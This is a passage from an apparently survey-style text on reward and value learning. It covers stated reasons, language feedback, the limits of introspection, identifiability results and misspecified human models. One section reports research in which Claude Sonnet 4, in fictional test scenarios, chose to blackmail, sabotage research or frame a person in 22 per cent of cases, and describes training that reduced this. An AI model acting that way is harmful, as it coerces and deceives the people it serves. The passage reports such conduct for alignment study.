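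They add that the two worlds could be told apart using direct, reliable declarations of preference, experiments, or justified limits on which worlds are possible. For a declaration to be reliable in this sense, the person must be more likely to make it when it is true than when it is false. Suppose the machine assigns equal probability to the smoker wanting to stop and wanting to go on smoking, and he then says, "I want to stop."

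| Chance he says it if he wants to stop | Chance he says it if he wants to smoke | Probability that he wants to stop, after he says it |
|---|---|---|
| 0.9 | 0.1 | 0.90 |
| 0.9 | 0.8 | 0.53 |
| 0.1 | 0.9 | 0.10 |

In the second row he usually says what his family wants to hear, so his words are almost no evidence of what he wants. In the third he says the opposite of what he wants. As with the orders he cancels, counting how often he says it can't show which row is right, so calling his speech "reliable" is a normative assumption.

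Alpay and Alpay don't claim to establish reliability. They prove that a valid digital signature can't show that a statement is true, since the signer may be mistaken, and they exclude coercion and psychological manipulation from their guarantees. When the evidence doesn't single out one action, their ideal procedure returns "unresolved", which they distinguish from advising the person to wait. The smoker's machine could also return "unresolved", but it would still have to choose whether to order the cigarettes.

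Their system also uses declarations that don't need to be accurate. The owner can sign a policy, and the system must follow it because it is signed, whether or not it reflects what would be best for the owner. The smoker could sign a policy in the morning against buying cigarettes, and the machine could obey without deciding whether he really wants to stop. But he could cancel that policy at nine in the evening by signing a new one, and the machine would have to obey that too.

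## Reasons given alongside choices

The smoker's signed policies would be more useful if he also said why he signed them. If he cancels tonight's cigarettes "because my daughter is coming", the machine learns what he wants on evenings when she visits. If he cancels them "because I coughed all night", it learns what he wants on nearly every evening. The cancellation is the same in both cases, but the reason shows which feature of the situation his choice depended on, and so what he would choose if the situation changed.

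### The large red box

*Causally Robust Reward Learning from Reason-Augmented Preference Feedback* (Hwang, Korkmaz et al., 2026) proposes a method for learning from such reasons. In its example, a robot is learning to pick up a box large enough to hold toys. In every comparison, a person sees one recording of the robot picking up a large red box and another of it picking up a small blue box, and prefers the large red one.

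Suppose a box scores w₁ for being large and w₂ for being red. The large red box then scores w₁ + w₂ more than the small blue one. If the person's choices show that this sum is 3, the weights could be 3 and 0, 0 and 3, or 1.5 each. More comparisons of the same sort measure the sum more precisely but don't determine the individual weights. When the robot later has to choose between a large blue box and a small red one, the right choice depends on w₁ − w₂, which could be 3, −3 or 0.

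If a person prefers a large red box to a small blue one, the choice alone doesn't show whether size or colour mattered. The person could settle this by saying "I prefer this one because it is larger". Comparing a large blue box with a small red one would also settle it, but a designer would first have to suspect that colour was the problem. Real recordings also differ in speed, smoothness, background and much else, and a person can name the difference that mattered without anyone having to list the rest.

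### Splitting a trajectory in two

The method uses a neural network called the *encoder* to turn each trajectory τ into a list of numbers, φ(τ). A language model, which stays fixed, turns the task description into a list θ and the stated reason into a list ψ, both the same length as φ(τ). The reward is φ(τ) · θ, the sum of the products of matching entries.

The program then divides φ(τ) into a part that points in the direction of the reason and a part at right angles to it:

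φ∥ = ((φ · ψ) / (ψ · ψ)) × ψ, and φ⊥ = φ − φ∥.

The reward divides in the same way, into r∥ = φ∥ · θ and r⊥ = φ⊥ · θ.

Suppose the lists have only two entries, with ψ = (1, 0) and θ = (0.8, 0.6). Early in training, the encoder might give (1, 2) for the recording with the large red box and (0, 0) for the other. The preferred recording then scores 2 higher, which predicts the person's choice well. But only 0.8 of that difference comes from the part aligned with the reason, and 1.2 comes from the rest.

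Training corrects this by adjusting the encoder to reduce three penalties:

- The *reason loss* requires r∥ to predict the preference on its own, using the Boltzmann formula. A lead of 0.8 gives the preferred recording a probability of only 0.69, so the encoder has to increase it.
- The *consistency loss* is the squared difference between the two recordings' values of r⊥, here 1.2², or 1.44. Reducing it stops anything unrelated to the reason from explaining the preference. A looser version only requires the difference in r∥ to be larger than the difference in r⊥.
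- The *ratio penalty* applies when r∥ makes up more than a set share of the reward, so that the encoder doesn't discard everything except the reason.

After training, the encoder might give (3, 1) and (0, 1). The lead is then 2.4, all of it aligned with the reason.

The encoder starts without any link between the word "larger" and the size of objects, and none of this teaches it one. If every task had paired large with red, the encoder could have encoded redness in the direction of the reason and avoided all three penalties. Hwang and colleagues made the larger cube red when the robot had to pick it up or pull it, and blue when the robot had to place or push it. The same reason came with every task, and only size matched it each time. A human listener would understand the reason from the sentence alone, but this method also needs varied tasks.

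### Swapped colours and a new task

The main test swapped the colours, so that a model that had learned to follow colour would prefer the wrong cube. Hwang and colleagues compared their method, using the strict consistency loss to split the trajectory, with a model trained on the same tasks without reasons and with one that used the reasons as an extra training signal but did not split the trajectory. The table gives the percentage of comparisons in which each model gave the preferred recording the higher reward, where guessing would score 50.

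| Test | No reasons | Reasons, no split | Reasons with split |
|---|---|---|---|
| Trained on two tasks, picking up | 60.0 | 62.0 | 82.0 |
| Trained on two tasks, placing | 82.0 | 80.0 | 94.0 |
| Trained on four tasks, average | 86.4 | 85.0 | 87.8 |
| Four tasks from camera images, average | 70.5 | 88.9 | 98.5 |
| New task, with a puck | 54.7 | 55.3 | 66.3 |

The reasons helped a great deal when the robot worked from camera images or had only two tasks to learn from. When it had four tasks and received each cube's size and colour as numbers, the reasons added less than two points, and the model without reasons did better on pulling. The different colour pairings across the four tasks probably supplied much of the information that the reasons would otherwise have added.

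When the researchers removed the consistency loss, average accuracy in the two-task test fell from 87 to 73 per cent, so most of the benefit came from tying the preference to the reason. The method still scored 78.3 per cent on picking up when only a quarter of the comparisons came with reasons.

The models learned from comparisons of a robot pushing a puck, pushing it round a wall, and lifting it over a wall to a goal. They were then tested on a new task, lifting the puck to a goal with no wall. The model trained with reasons judged 66.3 per cent of comparisons correctly, which is clearly better than the 54.7 per cent without reasons but still leaves about a third wrong.

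No person supplied any of these reasons. In the cube tests, a program attached "the cube is larger" to every comparison. In the puck tests, the simulator's true reward was a sum of components, such as keeping a firm grip and reaching the goal, and the program chose a component to cite with probability

P(reason j) = exp(Δⱼ) / Σ exp(Δₖ),

where Δⱼ is how much component j contributed to the preferred recording's lead. This is the Boltzmann formula with β = 1, applied to reasons. The simulated person knows every component of the reward and usually cites an important one. Hwang and colleagues acknowledge that real reasons may be noisy or expensive to collect.

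### Explaining why an attempt failed

People also give reasons when they reject something, as when someone turns down a film and says they wanted one from the 1990s. Xu, Nie and colleagues (2026), in *Formalizing Learning from Language Feedback with Provable Guarantees*, worked out when a machine can learn from such comments alone. In their model, the machine tries an action and reads a comment on it, but never sees the action's reward.

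The machine has a set of *hypotheses*, each a description of the situation, such as "the user enjoys fantasy films made this century". Xu and colleagues assume that the set includes the true hypothesis and that the machine can work out the reward of any action under any hypothesis. They also assume that it has access to a *verifier*, which takes an action, a comment and a hypothesis and returns a penalty between 0 and 1. A penalty of 0 means only that the comment is consistent with the hypothesis, which may still be false.

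Their last main assumption is that the feedback is *unbiased*, meaning that comments may be noisy, but on average the true hypothesis must have a penalty at least as low as any other. Under these assumptions, their algorithm's total regret over T attempts grows no faster than roughly T^(3/4), so the average regret per attempt shrinks towards zero.

How fast the machine can learn depends on what the comments contain. Xu and colleagues measure the difficulty by the longest series of attempts in which the reward of each one could still be uncertain after the feedback on those before it. Suppose the machine has to find a solution with four steps and ten possibilities for each step. Ignoring constant factors, their results give:

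| Feedback after each attempt | Difficulty |
|---|---|
| Whether the whole solution is right | 10,000 |
| Which step is the first wrong one | 40 |
| What the first wrong step should have been | 4 |
| The whole correct solution | 1 |

An explanation can therefore save a huge number of attempts if the feedback is unbiased. Suppose a machine suggests a clinic to the smoker and he answers that it is too far away. If he wants to quit, the machine should look for a nearer one. If he is content to smoke and is making a polite excuse, a verifier that treats his answer as true will favour the wrong hypothesis, however many clinics the machine suggests. The machine can't detect this error from the rewards, because it never observes them.

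Misunderstood reasons are easier to deal with than excuses. In *Constraint Tree Exploration for Learning from Language Feedback*, Li, Jiang and Li (2026) treat each requirement that a program extracts from a comment as a proposal to test. If the program infers that the user wants a film from the 1980s, it suggests several that also meet the requirements it has already accepted. It drops the new requirement if the user contradicts it and accepts it otherwise. If the user has a probability q of contradicting a wrong requirement after each suggestion, the requirement survives m suggestions with probability (1 − q)ᵐ. With q = 0.5 and five suggestions, that is about 3 per cent.

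In a film-recommendation test, this method succeeded in 73 per cent of runs with 20 attempts and 86 per cent with 60. Methods that simply gave a language model the same feedback succeeded in at most 42 and 48 per cent. When Li and colleagues replaced half of the extracted requirements with false ones, the method still succeeded in 60 per cent of runs, compared with 8 per cent for the best version that accepted each requirement immediately.

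The experimenters created the false requirements by adding a fault to the way the program read the comments. The comments came from a benchmark program with fixed requirements, and the contradiction detector remained reliable. If a person gives the same wrong reason every time, q is 0 and no number of tests will remove the wrong requirement.

### Teaching a model why

Reasons can also help when a language model is learning how to behave. *Teaching Claude Why* (Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues, 2026) describes experiments at Anthropic, which develops the Claude models. The researchers tested Claude Sonnet 4 in fictional situations where it could pursue a goal by blackmailing someone, sabotaging research or framing a person for a crime. It took this kind of action in 22 per cent of cases.

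They first trained it on about 10,000 examples of an assistant turning down similar opportunities. Although the examples were very close to the test, the rate fell only to 15 per cent. They then used examples in which the assistant discussed its ethics and values as it turned down the opportunity. The rate fell to about 3 per cent, and to about 1 per cent with nearly three times as much training text.

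In a third set of examples, which was much less like the test, a *user* faced an ethical dilemma and the assistant gave thoughtful advice. This set produced the same improvement with about one twenty-eighth as much text, and the resulting model also did better on a broader assessment of its conduct. The quality of the advice mattered, as the rate was 19 per cent when the researchers left out a step in which Claude rewrote each answer to fit the company's written principles.

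Like the choice of the large red box, an example of good conduct fits many lessons. A model that sees an assistant decline to blackmail an engineer could learn to avoid blackmail, to be honest, or only to be careful in stories about engineers. An explanation narrows the possibilities, which may be why the reasons helped, but the researchers admit that they don't fully understand why their methods work. The prompts that produced the better examples also asked for openness and respect for human decisions, so those examples may have differed in more than their reasons.

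The experiments test how well lessons generalise, not whether anyone recovered human values. Anthropic had already decided what the model should value and written it down, and Claude wrote the training examples. A machine trying to learn what the smoker wants needs true reasons from the smoker.

### Reasons that people get wrong

Psychologists have long doubted that people know why they do things. In *Telling More Than We Can Know*, Nisbett and Wilson (1977) describe a study in which 52 shoppers judged the quality of four identical pairs of stockings. They preferred the pair on the far right to the pair on the far left by almost four to one. No shopper mentioned position as a reason, and when the researchers asked about it, nearly all denied that it had affected them.

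Suppose a shopper says she chose the right-hand pair because of its knit, and a robot learns from her by the method with the split trajectory. The pairs differ only in position, but the reason loss requires the preferred pair to score higher in the direction of "better knit". The encoder can meet this requirement only by representing things on the right as better knitted. The method assumes that the choice and the reason are both correct, which is impossible here because both pairs have the same knit.

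In another study, women read an application for a job as a counsellor. The researchers varied five facts about the applicant, including her looks, her academic record and whether she had spilled coffee during the interview. They then compared how much each fact had influenced the readers' judgements with how much the readers thought it had. The correlation between the two was 0.94 for judgements of the applicant's intelligence, −0.31 for how much the readers liked her, and close to zero for two other judgements.

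People who were only told the facts, without reading the application, gave nearly the same answers about the facts' likely influence. Nisbett and Wilson concluded that people explain their judgements using shared theories about what usually influences them. These explanations are right when the true influence is a plausible one. If Nisbett and Wilson are right, a machine that already knew the culture's theories would learn little from asking people for their reasons.

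Johansson, Hall and colleagues (2005), in *Failure to detect mismatches between intention and outcome*, got people to give false reasons more directly. They showed 120 people pairs of photographs of women's faces and asked which was more attractive. Each person saw fifteen pairs. On three of them, the experimenter used sleight of hand to hand over the face the person had rejected, then asked why they had chosen it. People noticed the switch at once in only 13 per cent of the 354 such trials, and in at most 26 per cent when later mentions were counted.

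The others explained a choice they had not made, and some cited features that only the wrong face had. These explanations were as detailed, emotional and confident as those for real choices, so a machine could not pick out the false ones by how confident the speaker sounded. A few people did describe the face they had originally chosen.

The effect isn't limited to faces. Hall et al. (2010), in *Magic at the Marketplace*, switched jams and teas after people had tasted or smelled them, and people detected no more than a third of the switches. *Aligning to Illusions* (2026) used the same method with 50 people comparing AI-written texts, the kind of work that RLHF depends on. Each person faced four switches, and 39 people missed all four. But some who didn't report a switch still gave reasons that fitted their original choice. Developers who collected reasons could therefore look for ones that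 don't fit the recorded choice, and catch some errors they would miss if they had only the choice.

### How far to trust a stated reason

Nisbett and Wilson acknowledged that they had chosen situations in which they expected people to be wrong, and that some shoppers may have denied the effect of position to avoid looking foolish. Adair and Spinner (1981), in *Subjects' access to cognitive processes*, argued that Nisbett and Wilson's review of earlier research was selective, and that participants' ideas about what the experimenters expected could explain the results. *Telling Just What We Know* (2025) argues that sceptics confuse the causes of a decision with the process of deciding. The shopper may know that she was comparing the knit, even if she doesn't know that the position of the stockings biased the comparison.

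This matters for value learning because the cause of a choice isn't always what the person wants. Hardly anyone wants stockings because they are on the right. A shopper who says she chose a pair for its knit may be wrong about what caused her choice but right about what she cares about. A machine could keep her reason and treat her choice as a mistake, using the reason as a standard for judging her choices, much as Armstrong used meta-preferences. The designer would have to decide when the machine should do this. It would be wrong to do so with the switched photographs, because people praised features of a face they had rejected.

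*Introspective access to value-based multi-attribute choice processes* (Morris, Carlson and colleagues, 2025) provides the best evidence in favour of stated reasons. Participants made 100 choices between rental homes, or between films, that varied in nine attributes, such as size and traffic for the homes. They then reported how much weight they had given each attribute, and the researchers separately calculated the weights that best fitted each person's choices. The average correlation between reported and calculated weights was 0.80 and 0.86 in two studies of homes, and 0.57 in a study of films. Decision scientists who read a description of the home studies had predicted 0.44.

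Shared theories don't explain this accuracy. Morris and colleagues showed each person's choices to an observer and paid the observer to work out the weights. The observers' correlations were lower than the choosers' own by 0.17 for homes and 0.25 for films, so people seem to know something about their own decisions that others can't infer from watching. But the choosers' accuracy varied from nearly perfect to worse than chance, and none of the traits the researchers measured reliably predicted who would be accurate, so it is hard to know in advance whose reasons a machine should trust.

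These findings are compatible with the stockings result. People seem able to report how they weighed the considerations they had in mind, but much less able to report influences that nobody would think to list. There would therefore be more reason to trust people's answers if a machine asked them to weigh listed attributes than if it asked an open "why?" and treated the reply as complete.

In both home studies and the film study, however, a report counted as accurate if it matched the person's choices. A smoker might accurately report that he buys cigarettes because they calm him and that he gives his health almost no weight. The machine could then infer how he decides, but not whether the low weight on his health is a preference or a symptom of his addiction.

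## How much each kind of feedback leaves open when the human model is right

Suppose the machine has a correct model of how the smoker acts, compares evenings and presses buttons, including the effect of his cravings, and can collect unlimited feedback. Several reward functions may still fit all of that feedback, as two did for the walk home past the tobacconist's. Skalse, Farrugia-Roberts and colleagues (2023), in *Invariance in Policy Optimisation and Partial Identifiability in Reward Learning*, worked out how much would remain unknown for the most common kinds of feedback.

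### Rewards that feedback cannot separate

They represent a kind of feedback as a function, f, that takes a person's reward function and returns all the data the person would ever produce. If f(R₁) = f(R₂), no amount of that feedback can separate R₁ from R₂. Each kind of feedback therefore sorts the possible reward functions into groups, and a machine can learn at most which group contains the true one.

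Whether that is enough depends on what the machine is for. Let g(R) be whatever it has to work out from the reward function, such as the best policy. The ambiguity is harmless if, for every pair of reward functions,

f(R₁) = f(R₂) implies g(R₁) = g(R₂).

For example, a machine can pick tonight's film if it has a group whose members share a favourite, but it needs smaller groups to find a second choice as well.

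Feedback can fail to reveal several kinds of change to a reward function:

- *Rescaling* changes the units of reward.
- *Potential shaping* adds loans of reward, as in the example of the tobacconist's.
- *Redistribution* moves reward between the chance outcomes of an action and keeps their average the same. If a bus is equally likely to stop at either of two doors, rewards of 1 and 1 for the doors are equivalent to rewards of 3 and −1.
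- *Masking* changes the reward for steps that never come up, such as walking through a wall.

The table shows what unlimited feedback would leave open in a single environment, if the machine knows β wherever the person is noisy.

| Feedback | What remains undetermined |
|---|---|
| The policy of someone who always acts optimally | Any change that keeps the best actions best |
| The policy of a Boltzmann-rational person | Potential shaping and redistribution |
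| Noisy comparisons of clips of any length | Only the rewards for impossible steps |
| Noisy comparisons of whole trajectories | Potential shaping that lends the same amount at every starting point, and the rewards for steps nobody can reach |
| Error-free comparisons of clips | At least the units and the rewards for impossible steps, and in some environments more |

A perfect demonstrator reveals the least because, like the no-regret learner, they show only what is best. If the machine sees only what the person does, and not what they would do in every situation, it learns even less about places they avoid. Someone who never goes down to the cellar may find it slightly unpleasant or unbearable. The machine can tell only that the cellar isn't pleasant enough to be worth the trip.

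Noisy comparisons reveal more than error-free ones because the rate of mistakes depends on how much better one option is than the other. Suppose a traveller ranks three results of a journey: missing dinner, arriving late and arriving on time. The slow train always arrives late. The fast train is on time half the time and otherwise misses dinner. If the three results are worth 0, 1 and 3, the fast train is better, with an average of 1.5. If they are worth 0, 1 and 1.5, its average is 0.75 and the slow train is better. A traveller who never makes a mistake ranks the results in the same order in both cases, so their rankings don't show which train is better. A Boltzmann-rational traveller with β = 1 would prefer arriving on time to arriving late in 88 per cent of comparisons in the first case and 62 per cent in the second.

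Skalse and colleagues warn that this depends heavily on the exact form of the noise and on having enough data to measure each probability precisely. Many other kinds of noise would not reveal the size of the gap. The result that clip comparisons leave very little open also depends on some odd questions, such as whether a single step is better than an empty clip.

How much comparisons leave open also depends on how people judge the clips they compare. *On Generalizing Preference-based Reinforcement Learning to Multi-Objective Problems* (2026) mentions earlier work in which rewards were easier to identify if people judged clips by how far the behaviour fell short of the best possible than if they judged the total reward each clip contained.

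### A remainder that is harmless until something changes

In a fixed environment with a correct human model, most of these remaining ambiguities are harmless. Skalse and Abate (2024), in *Partial Identifiability and Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, showed that all the reward functions that fit a Boltzmann-rational person's policy rank every policy in the same order, so a machine could use any of them, even if it can't carry out the best policy. The reward functions that fit an optimal policy all rank the same policy best but usually rank the others differently. *Fast Rates for Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2026) extends the analysis of noisy demonstrators to continuous states and actions, such as the joint angles of a robot arm, and finds a similar ambiguity.

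Skalse and Abate illustrate the harmless case with three places. A person can go straight from the first to the last or visit the middle one on the way. Going straight is worth 1.5, the step to the middle is worth 0 and the step from there to the end is worth 2. With a discount factor of 0.9, the detour is worth 0.9 × 2 = 1.8, so the person takes it. Adding 0.9 × 10 = 9 to the first step of the detour and subtracting 10 from the second makes them worth 9 and −8, but the detour is still worth 9 − 0.9 × 8 = 1.8. The best route is always the same under both reward functions, so it doesn't matter which one the machine learns.

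But suppose the designer makes the machine slightly more patient than the person, with a discount factor of 0.99. Under the original rewards the detour is worth 1.98, so the machine should still take it. Under the altered rewards the detour is worth 9 − 0.99 × 8 = 1.08, so the machine goes straight. A bigger loan would cause the same reversal with a smaller difference in patience.

A change in the physical environment can be worse. Skalse and Abate describe a grid so slippery that someone who moves right is equally likely to land on the square straight to the right or on either of the squares diagonally above and below it. The other directions work the same way. These two reward functions fit their description:

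| Where the person lands | Reward A | Reward B |
|---|---|---|
| Straight right | 1 | −1 |
| Diagonally right | 1 | 2 |
| Straight up or down | 0 | 0 |
| Diagonally left | −1 | −2 |
| Straight left | −1 | 1 |

On the slippery grid, moving right is worth 1 on average under both reward functions, moving left is worth −1, and moving up or down is worth 0. A person with reward function A therefore behaves the same as a person with B, however long the machine watches. If the floor dries and every move goes in the intended direction, the best move is right under A and left under B.

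A machine that favours simple rewards would probably choose A, and would probably be right. But favouring simple rewards is an assumption about the person, because the behaviour fits B equally well. A designer could instead rule out rewards that depend on where a step ends. This removes B but brings back the problem with the closed tobacconist's, which arose because the rewards did not depend on where each step ended.

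Skalse and Abate proved that these failures are general. They measured the distance between two reward functions on a scale from 0 to 1, where 0 means that both rank all policies in the same order. If the new environment differs from the old one in even a single state, some reward functions that fit the old behaviour are at distance 1 from each other in the new one. This is the worst case, so a machine may well do better in practice, but the data don't guarantee it.

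### Demonstrations first, comparisons later

Real machines never have unlimited feedback, so it also matters how quickly each kind narrows down the candidate reward functions. Jeon and colleagues tested this in 2020 on eight grids of 25 by 25 coloured squares, four for learning and four for testing. The reward depended on how much red, green and blue the machine passed over. The machine could ask for ten pieces of feedback, and each time it picked the question predicted to leave the fewest candidates. They repeated this for 50 true rewards.

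Demonstrations were best early on, when the machine had little information, and comparisons were better later for fine-tuning. A machine that could request both had less regret on the test grids than one that used only demonstrations, and it reached that level with fewer questions than one that used only comparisons. Other researchers had already chosen the same order by hand for robot motion and Atari games.

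Early demonstrations are informative because each one shows that one route is at least as good as every alternative. A comparison has only two possible answers, so none is guaranteed to eliminate more than half of the candidates. But once the machine has learned which routes are best, another demonstration adds little, while a comparison can still show which of two routes is better even if nobody would choose either.

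Larian and colleagues examined the same trade-off in July 2026 with four kinds of feedback. They assumed that the reward is a weighted sum of features, such as the number of grey and white squares on a route, and that the person never makes a mistake. Every piece of feedback then becomes one or more conditions of the form

w · (Φ(preferred trajectory) − Φ(other trajectory)) ≥ 0,

where w is the list of weights and Φ adds up the features along a trajectory. With two features, the possible weights fill a disc, and each condition cuts it along a line through the centre. What remains is a wedge, and a thinner wedge means less ambiguity.

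| Feedback available | Least ambiguity → most ambiguity |
|---|---|
| Five queries | Demonstrations, comparisons, corrections, emergency stops |
| Unlimited | Comparisons, corrections, demonstrations, emergency stops |

The wedge was already narrow after a single demonstration. With comparisons it narrowed more slowly, and after 20 queries it was still slightly wider than with demonstrations. With corrections and stops, it levelled off while still wide.

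Larian and colleagues also proved that unlimited comparisons leave less ambiguity than demonstrations, corrections or stops, provided that at least one comparison adds something the other kind of feedback doesn't already imply. This follows almost directly from their setup, which treats all feedback as comparisons between trajectories but lets only explicit comparisons involve any pair. A demonstration compares the best trajectory with others from the same starting point, so it never ranks two inferior ones. A correction also compares trajectories with the same starting point. A stop compares carrying on with staying put, so the machine learns nothing about features that its planned trajectory wouldn't have met.

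The proof does not rank corrections, demonstrations and stops against one another. Their order comes from calculations on one small grid, and it can change. On grids with lava, stops worked better than comparisons when the machine asked its questions at random. Avoiding lava mattered most, and people stopped the machine just before it entered the lava, whereas two randomly chosen trajectories rarely differed in whether they touched lava.

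The value of a stop also depends on the assumed model of the person who makes it. Baur, Metz and colleagues (2026), in *MAVRL*, assume that people grow more likely to intervene as the machine's mistakes pile up. In their model, the chance of a stop at a given moment is

1 − exp(−λ × accumulated shortfall),

where the shortfall is how much worse the machine's actions have been than the best available ones, with older mistakes counting for less, and λ measures how unforgiving the person is. If λ is 0.1, a shortfall of 1 gives a 10 per cent chance of a stop and a shortfall of 5 gives 39 per cent. The *timing* of a stop is then evidence of how bad the behaviour was, which the model used by Larian and colleagues ignores.

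### Why one environment may not be enough

Combining two kinds of feedback helps when each can separate rewards that the other can't. Skalse and colleagues proved this, but they found that most kinds of feedback fail to separate many of the same rewards in a fixed environment. They suggested that changing the environment would help more.

Larian and colleagues give a condition for when it helps. Suppose a household robot carries drinks from the hall to the kitchen, and its owner doesn't want it to cross carpet or wet floor. In the first house, every route crosses exactly two squares of carpet, but some routes also cross wet floor. Carpet therefore adds the same amount to every route's total, so the robot will learn from the owner's comparisons, corrections and demonstrations that wet floor is bad, but however many the owner gives, it will learn nothing about carpet.

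In a second house, one route crosses four squares of carpet and the other crosses three wet squares. The table gives each route's total reward under two reward functions that imply the same answer to every question anyone could ask in the first house.

| Reward per square | Carpet route in the second house | Wet route in the second house |
|---|---|---|
| Carpet −2, wet floor −1 | −8 | −3 |
| Carpet 2, wet floor −1 | 8 | −3 |

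A single comparison in the second house would show which is right. In general, feedback in an environment can reveal only the combinations of features in which its possible trajectories differ. Larian and colleagues proved that if trajectories in a second environment differ in some new combination, then even unlimited feedback in the first fails to rule out at least one wrong reward function that feedback in the second could rule out.

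Larian and colleagues compared two small grids with the same features and the same true reward. They found that all the reward weights consistent with optimal behaviour in the first grid were also consistent with it in the second, but not the other way round. A robot taught in the first grid would therefore behave well in both, while one taught only in the second might fail in the first. They then sampled 200 layouts of six squares each and used all the optimal demonstrations each layout allowed. Some layouts left only a narrow range of possible weights, and others left a much larger one.

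They turned this into a teaching method. A program lists every condition on the weights that any feedback in any training environment could provide. It keeps adding the environment that contributes the most new conditions until it has covered the whole list, then chooses individual pieces of feedback from those environments in the same way. They tested the method on 50 ordinary grids and 50 with lava, holding back ten of each. On the ordinary grids, the learned rewards led to perfect behaviour in all the held-back layouts with any of the four kinds of feedback. Spreading the same number of queries evenly over the environments did worse. On average, the method needed about four environments with demonstrations on ordinary grids and twelve with stops on lava grids. In one published set of lava maps, stops were the only kind of feedback that still left some regret.

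However, the program has to know the true reward to choose the feedback. The results therefore show how well a teacher could do who already knew exactly what the person wanted, and a machine still trying to learn that could not choose feedback this way. Choosing the environments is more practical, because which features vary between routes depends on the layout and not on anyone's preferences. A designer who had thought to include carpet as a feature could look for houses where carpet and wet floor vary separately before asking the owner anything.

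Jeon and colleagues give a less demanding example, in which a robot arm had to keep suitable distances from a person and a table without taking too long. A designer wrote a reward function that worked in two training environments. Many other reward functions produced the same motion there, but some of them brought the arm too close to the person or the table in two new environments. After the designer improved one of the robot's paths and answered one comparison, every remaining reward function produced the right motion in all four environments.

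### Six kinds of feedback in larger simulations

The grids have only a few features, which designers chose in advance. In *Reward Learning from Multiple Feedback Types*, Metz and colleagues used ten larger environments, including simulated walking bodies, a robot arm and highway driving. Their neural networks had to learn the reward from raw states and actions. They tested six kinds of feedback: ratings from 1 to 10, comparisons, demonstrations, corrections, descriptions and comparisons between descriptions. For each kind, they generated 10,000 pieces of feedback, trained a reward network on them and then trained an agent on the network's rewards.

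Descriptions and comparisons between descriptions generally produced the best agents, although demonstrations worked best in a swimming task. Other kinds of feedback matched or beat ordinary comparisons, the usual feedback in RLHF. Averaging the six reward networks worked as well as the best single kind of feedback for one walking body, but no better than the average kind for another.

Much of the descriptions' success comes from how the researchers made them. A program grouped similar moments into clusters and reported each cluster's average true reward. A person would have to put a number on a cluster of joint angles and speeds, and Metz and colleagues acknowledge that such feedback would be hard to collect from people.

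They also checked how closely each learned reward followed the true one, but this was a poor predictor of how well the agent performed. A humanoid body moved almost as well as the expert with rewards that correlated only weakly with the true ones, while a four-legged one did badly despite a strong correlation. Potential shaping makes the humanoid result less surprising, but it also means a reward function that works in training may fail elsewhere. Baur and colleagues tested agents in altered environments and found that rewards learned jointly from demonstrations, comparisons, ratings and stops held up better than rewards learned from any one of them.

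### What simulated people can show

All these experiments used simulated people, which were programs that generated feedback from a known reward by a formula. The negative results are therefore more dependable than the positive ones. If unlimited feedback from a simulated owner can't convey the owner's view of carpet in the first house, a machine that interprets real owners by the same formula can't learn it there either. The positive results, like the earlier ones for simulated people choosing between an off switch and a correction, hold for real people only if they behave as the formula assumes.

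The rankings of different kinds of feedback are the hardest to apply to people, because they depend on how well people give each kind. Larian and colleagues gave their simulated teacher perfect judgement in all four kinds. Metz and colleagues added noise in some tests, on a comparable scale for every kind, and called for experiments with people to find realistic amounts. Someone may be good at saying which of two videos of a robot arm looks safer but very bad at steering the arm. A machine might then learn more from five of their comparisons than from five of their demonstrations.

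## What happens when the human model is wrong

The results in the last section hold when the machine has an exact model of how people choose. Skalse and Abate point out that a complete account of how preferences produce behaviour would answer many of the main questions in psychology and cognitive science. They expect every model of a person to contain some error, except perhaps in very narrow tasks. Steinhardt and Evans, who described the smoker Bob, feared that small errors in the model would cause large errors in the inferred goals. Later researchers tried to find out when that happens.

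### Options the person never noticed

A shopper buys an expensive packet of peanuts in flashy packaging because they didn't notice the cheaper, fuller packet next to it. A machine that assumes the shopper compared the two will infer that they like flashy packaging, high prices and fewer peanuts. Freedman, Shah and Dragan (2020) use this example in *Choice Set Misspecification in Reward Inference* to introduce errors about the choice set, the options a person was choosing among.

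A small calculation shows how wrong the inference can be. A guest wants to reach the kitchen with dry feet and knows two routes, one across three squares of wet floor and one across four. The guest takes the one with three. A household robot tries to infer whether each wet square is worth −1 or 1 to the guest. It gives each value a prior probability of one half and assumes the guest is Boltzmann-rational with β = 1.

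| Wet squares on the routes the robot thinks the guest considered | Probability that the guest dislikes wet floor |
|---|---|
| 3, 4 (correct) | 0.73 |
| 0, 1, 3 | 0.04 |
| 0, 1, 3, 4 | 0.12 |
| 0, 1, 3, 4, 5, 6 | 0.52 |

In the second row, the robot knows about two better routes that the guest hasn't discovered, and doesn't know about the worse one that the guest avoided. To the robot, the guest seems to have picked the wettest route available, so it becomes almost certain of the opposite of the truth.

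Freedman and colleagues sorted such errors by whether the person had access to the best option, and by whether the machine's list leaves out options the person had, adds options the person didn't have, or does both. They simulated people demonstrating routes across four grids containing lava, with 24 pairs of choice sets for each type of error. The table shows how much reward the machine lost, on average, compared with a machine that knew the right choice set. A negative number means the error helped.

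| Did the person have the best option? | Machine's list | Average loss |
|---|---|---|
| Yes | Leaves options out | 0.04 |
| Yes | Adds options | −0.04 |
| Yes | Does both | −0.001 |
| No | Adds options | 0.23 |
| No | Does both | 2.06 |

The median loss was zero for every type, because the machine's beliefs often didn't change enough to alter its plan. The large average in the last row comes from a few very large losses, the worst of which was 24.7. The person's choice can be the worst option on the machine's list only with this type of error, unless the person had just one option, as the shopper did.

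The first two averages cancel exactly, and Freedman and colleagues proved why. Suppose the person would choose the same option from list X as from list Y. The machine loses some amount if the person has X and it assumes Y, and gains the same amount if the lists are swapped, so the expected loss is zero when both cases are equally likely. But designers' mistakes probably don't balance like this. A designer who lists every product on a shelf will regularly assume shoppers considered products they never saw, and will rarely leave out products they did consider.

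Freedman and colleagues suggest that designers should err towards long lists. A longer list helped with the wet floor only because the extra routes were worse than the one the guest took. In a further test, they simulated a person who considered only routes that ended at the goal. The machine's list also included routes that stopped short and avoided the lava, and the machine lost 0.67 despite having the longer list.

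When someone picks an option that isn't on the machine's list of their options, the machine can detect that the list is wrong and fall back on something cautious. It can't detect the error this way if the list includes an option the person never considered. For example, if a smoker has never heard of a free clinic for quitting, a machine that lists the clinic among his options will treat his absence from it as evidence that he is content to smoke.

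### Irrational people can be easier to read

Chan and colleagues found that a machine can often learn more from an irrational person than from a perfectly rational one, if it has an accurate model of how the person errs. They simulated people with eight kinds of irrationality, including short-sightedness, optimism and an exaggerated sense of control, in 20 small random environments. For seven of the eight, at least one strength of the bias revealed more about the person's rewards than perfect rationality did.

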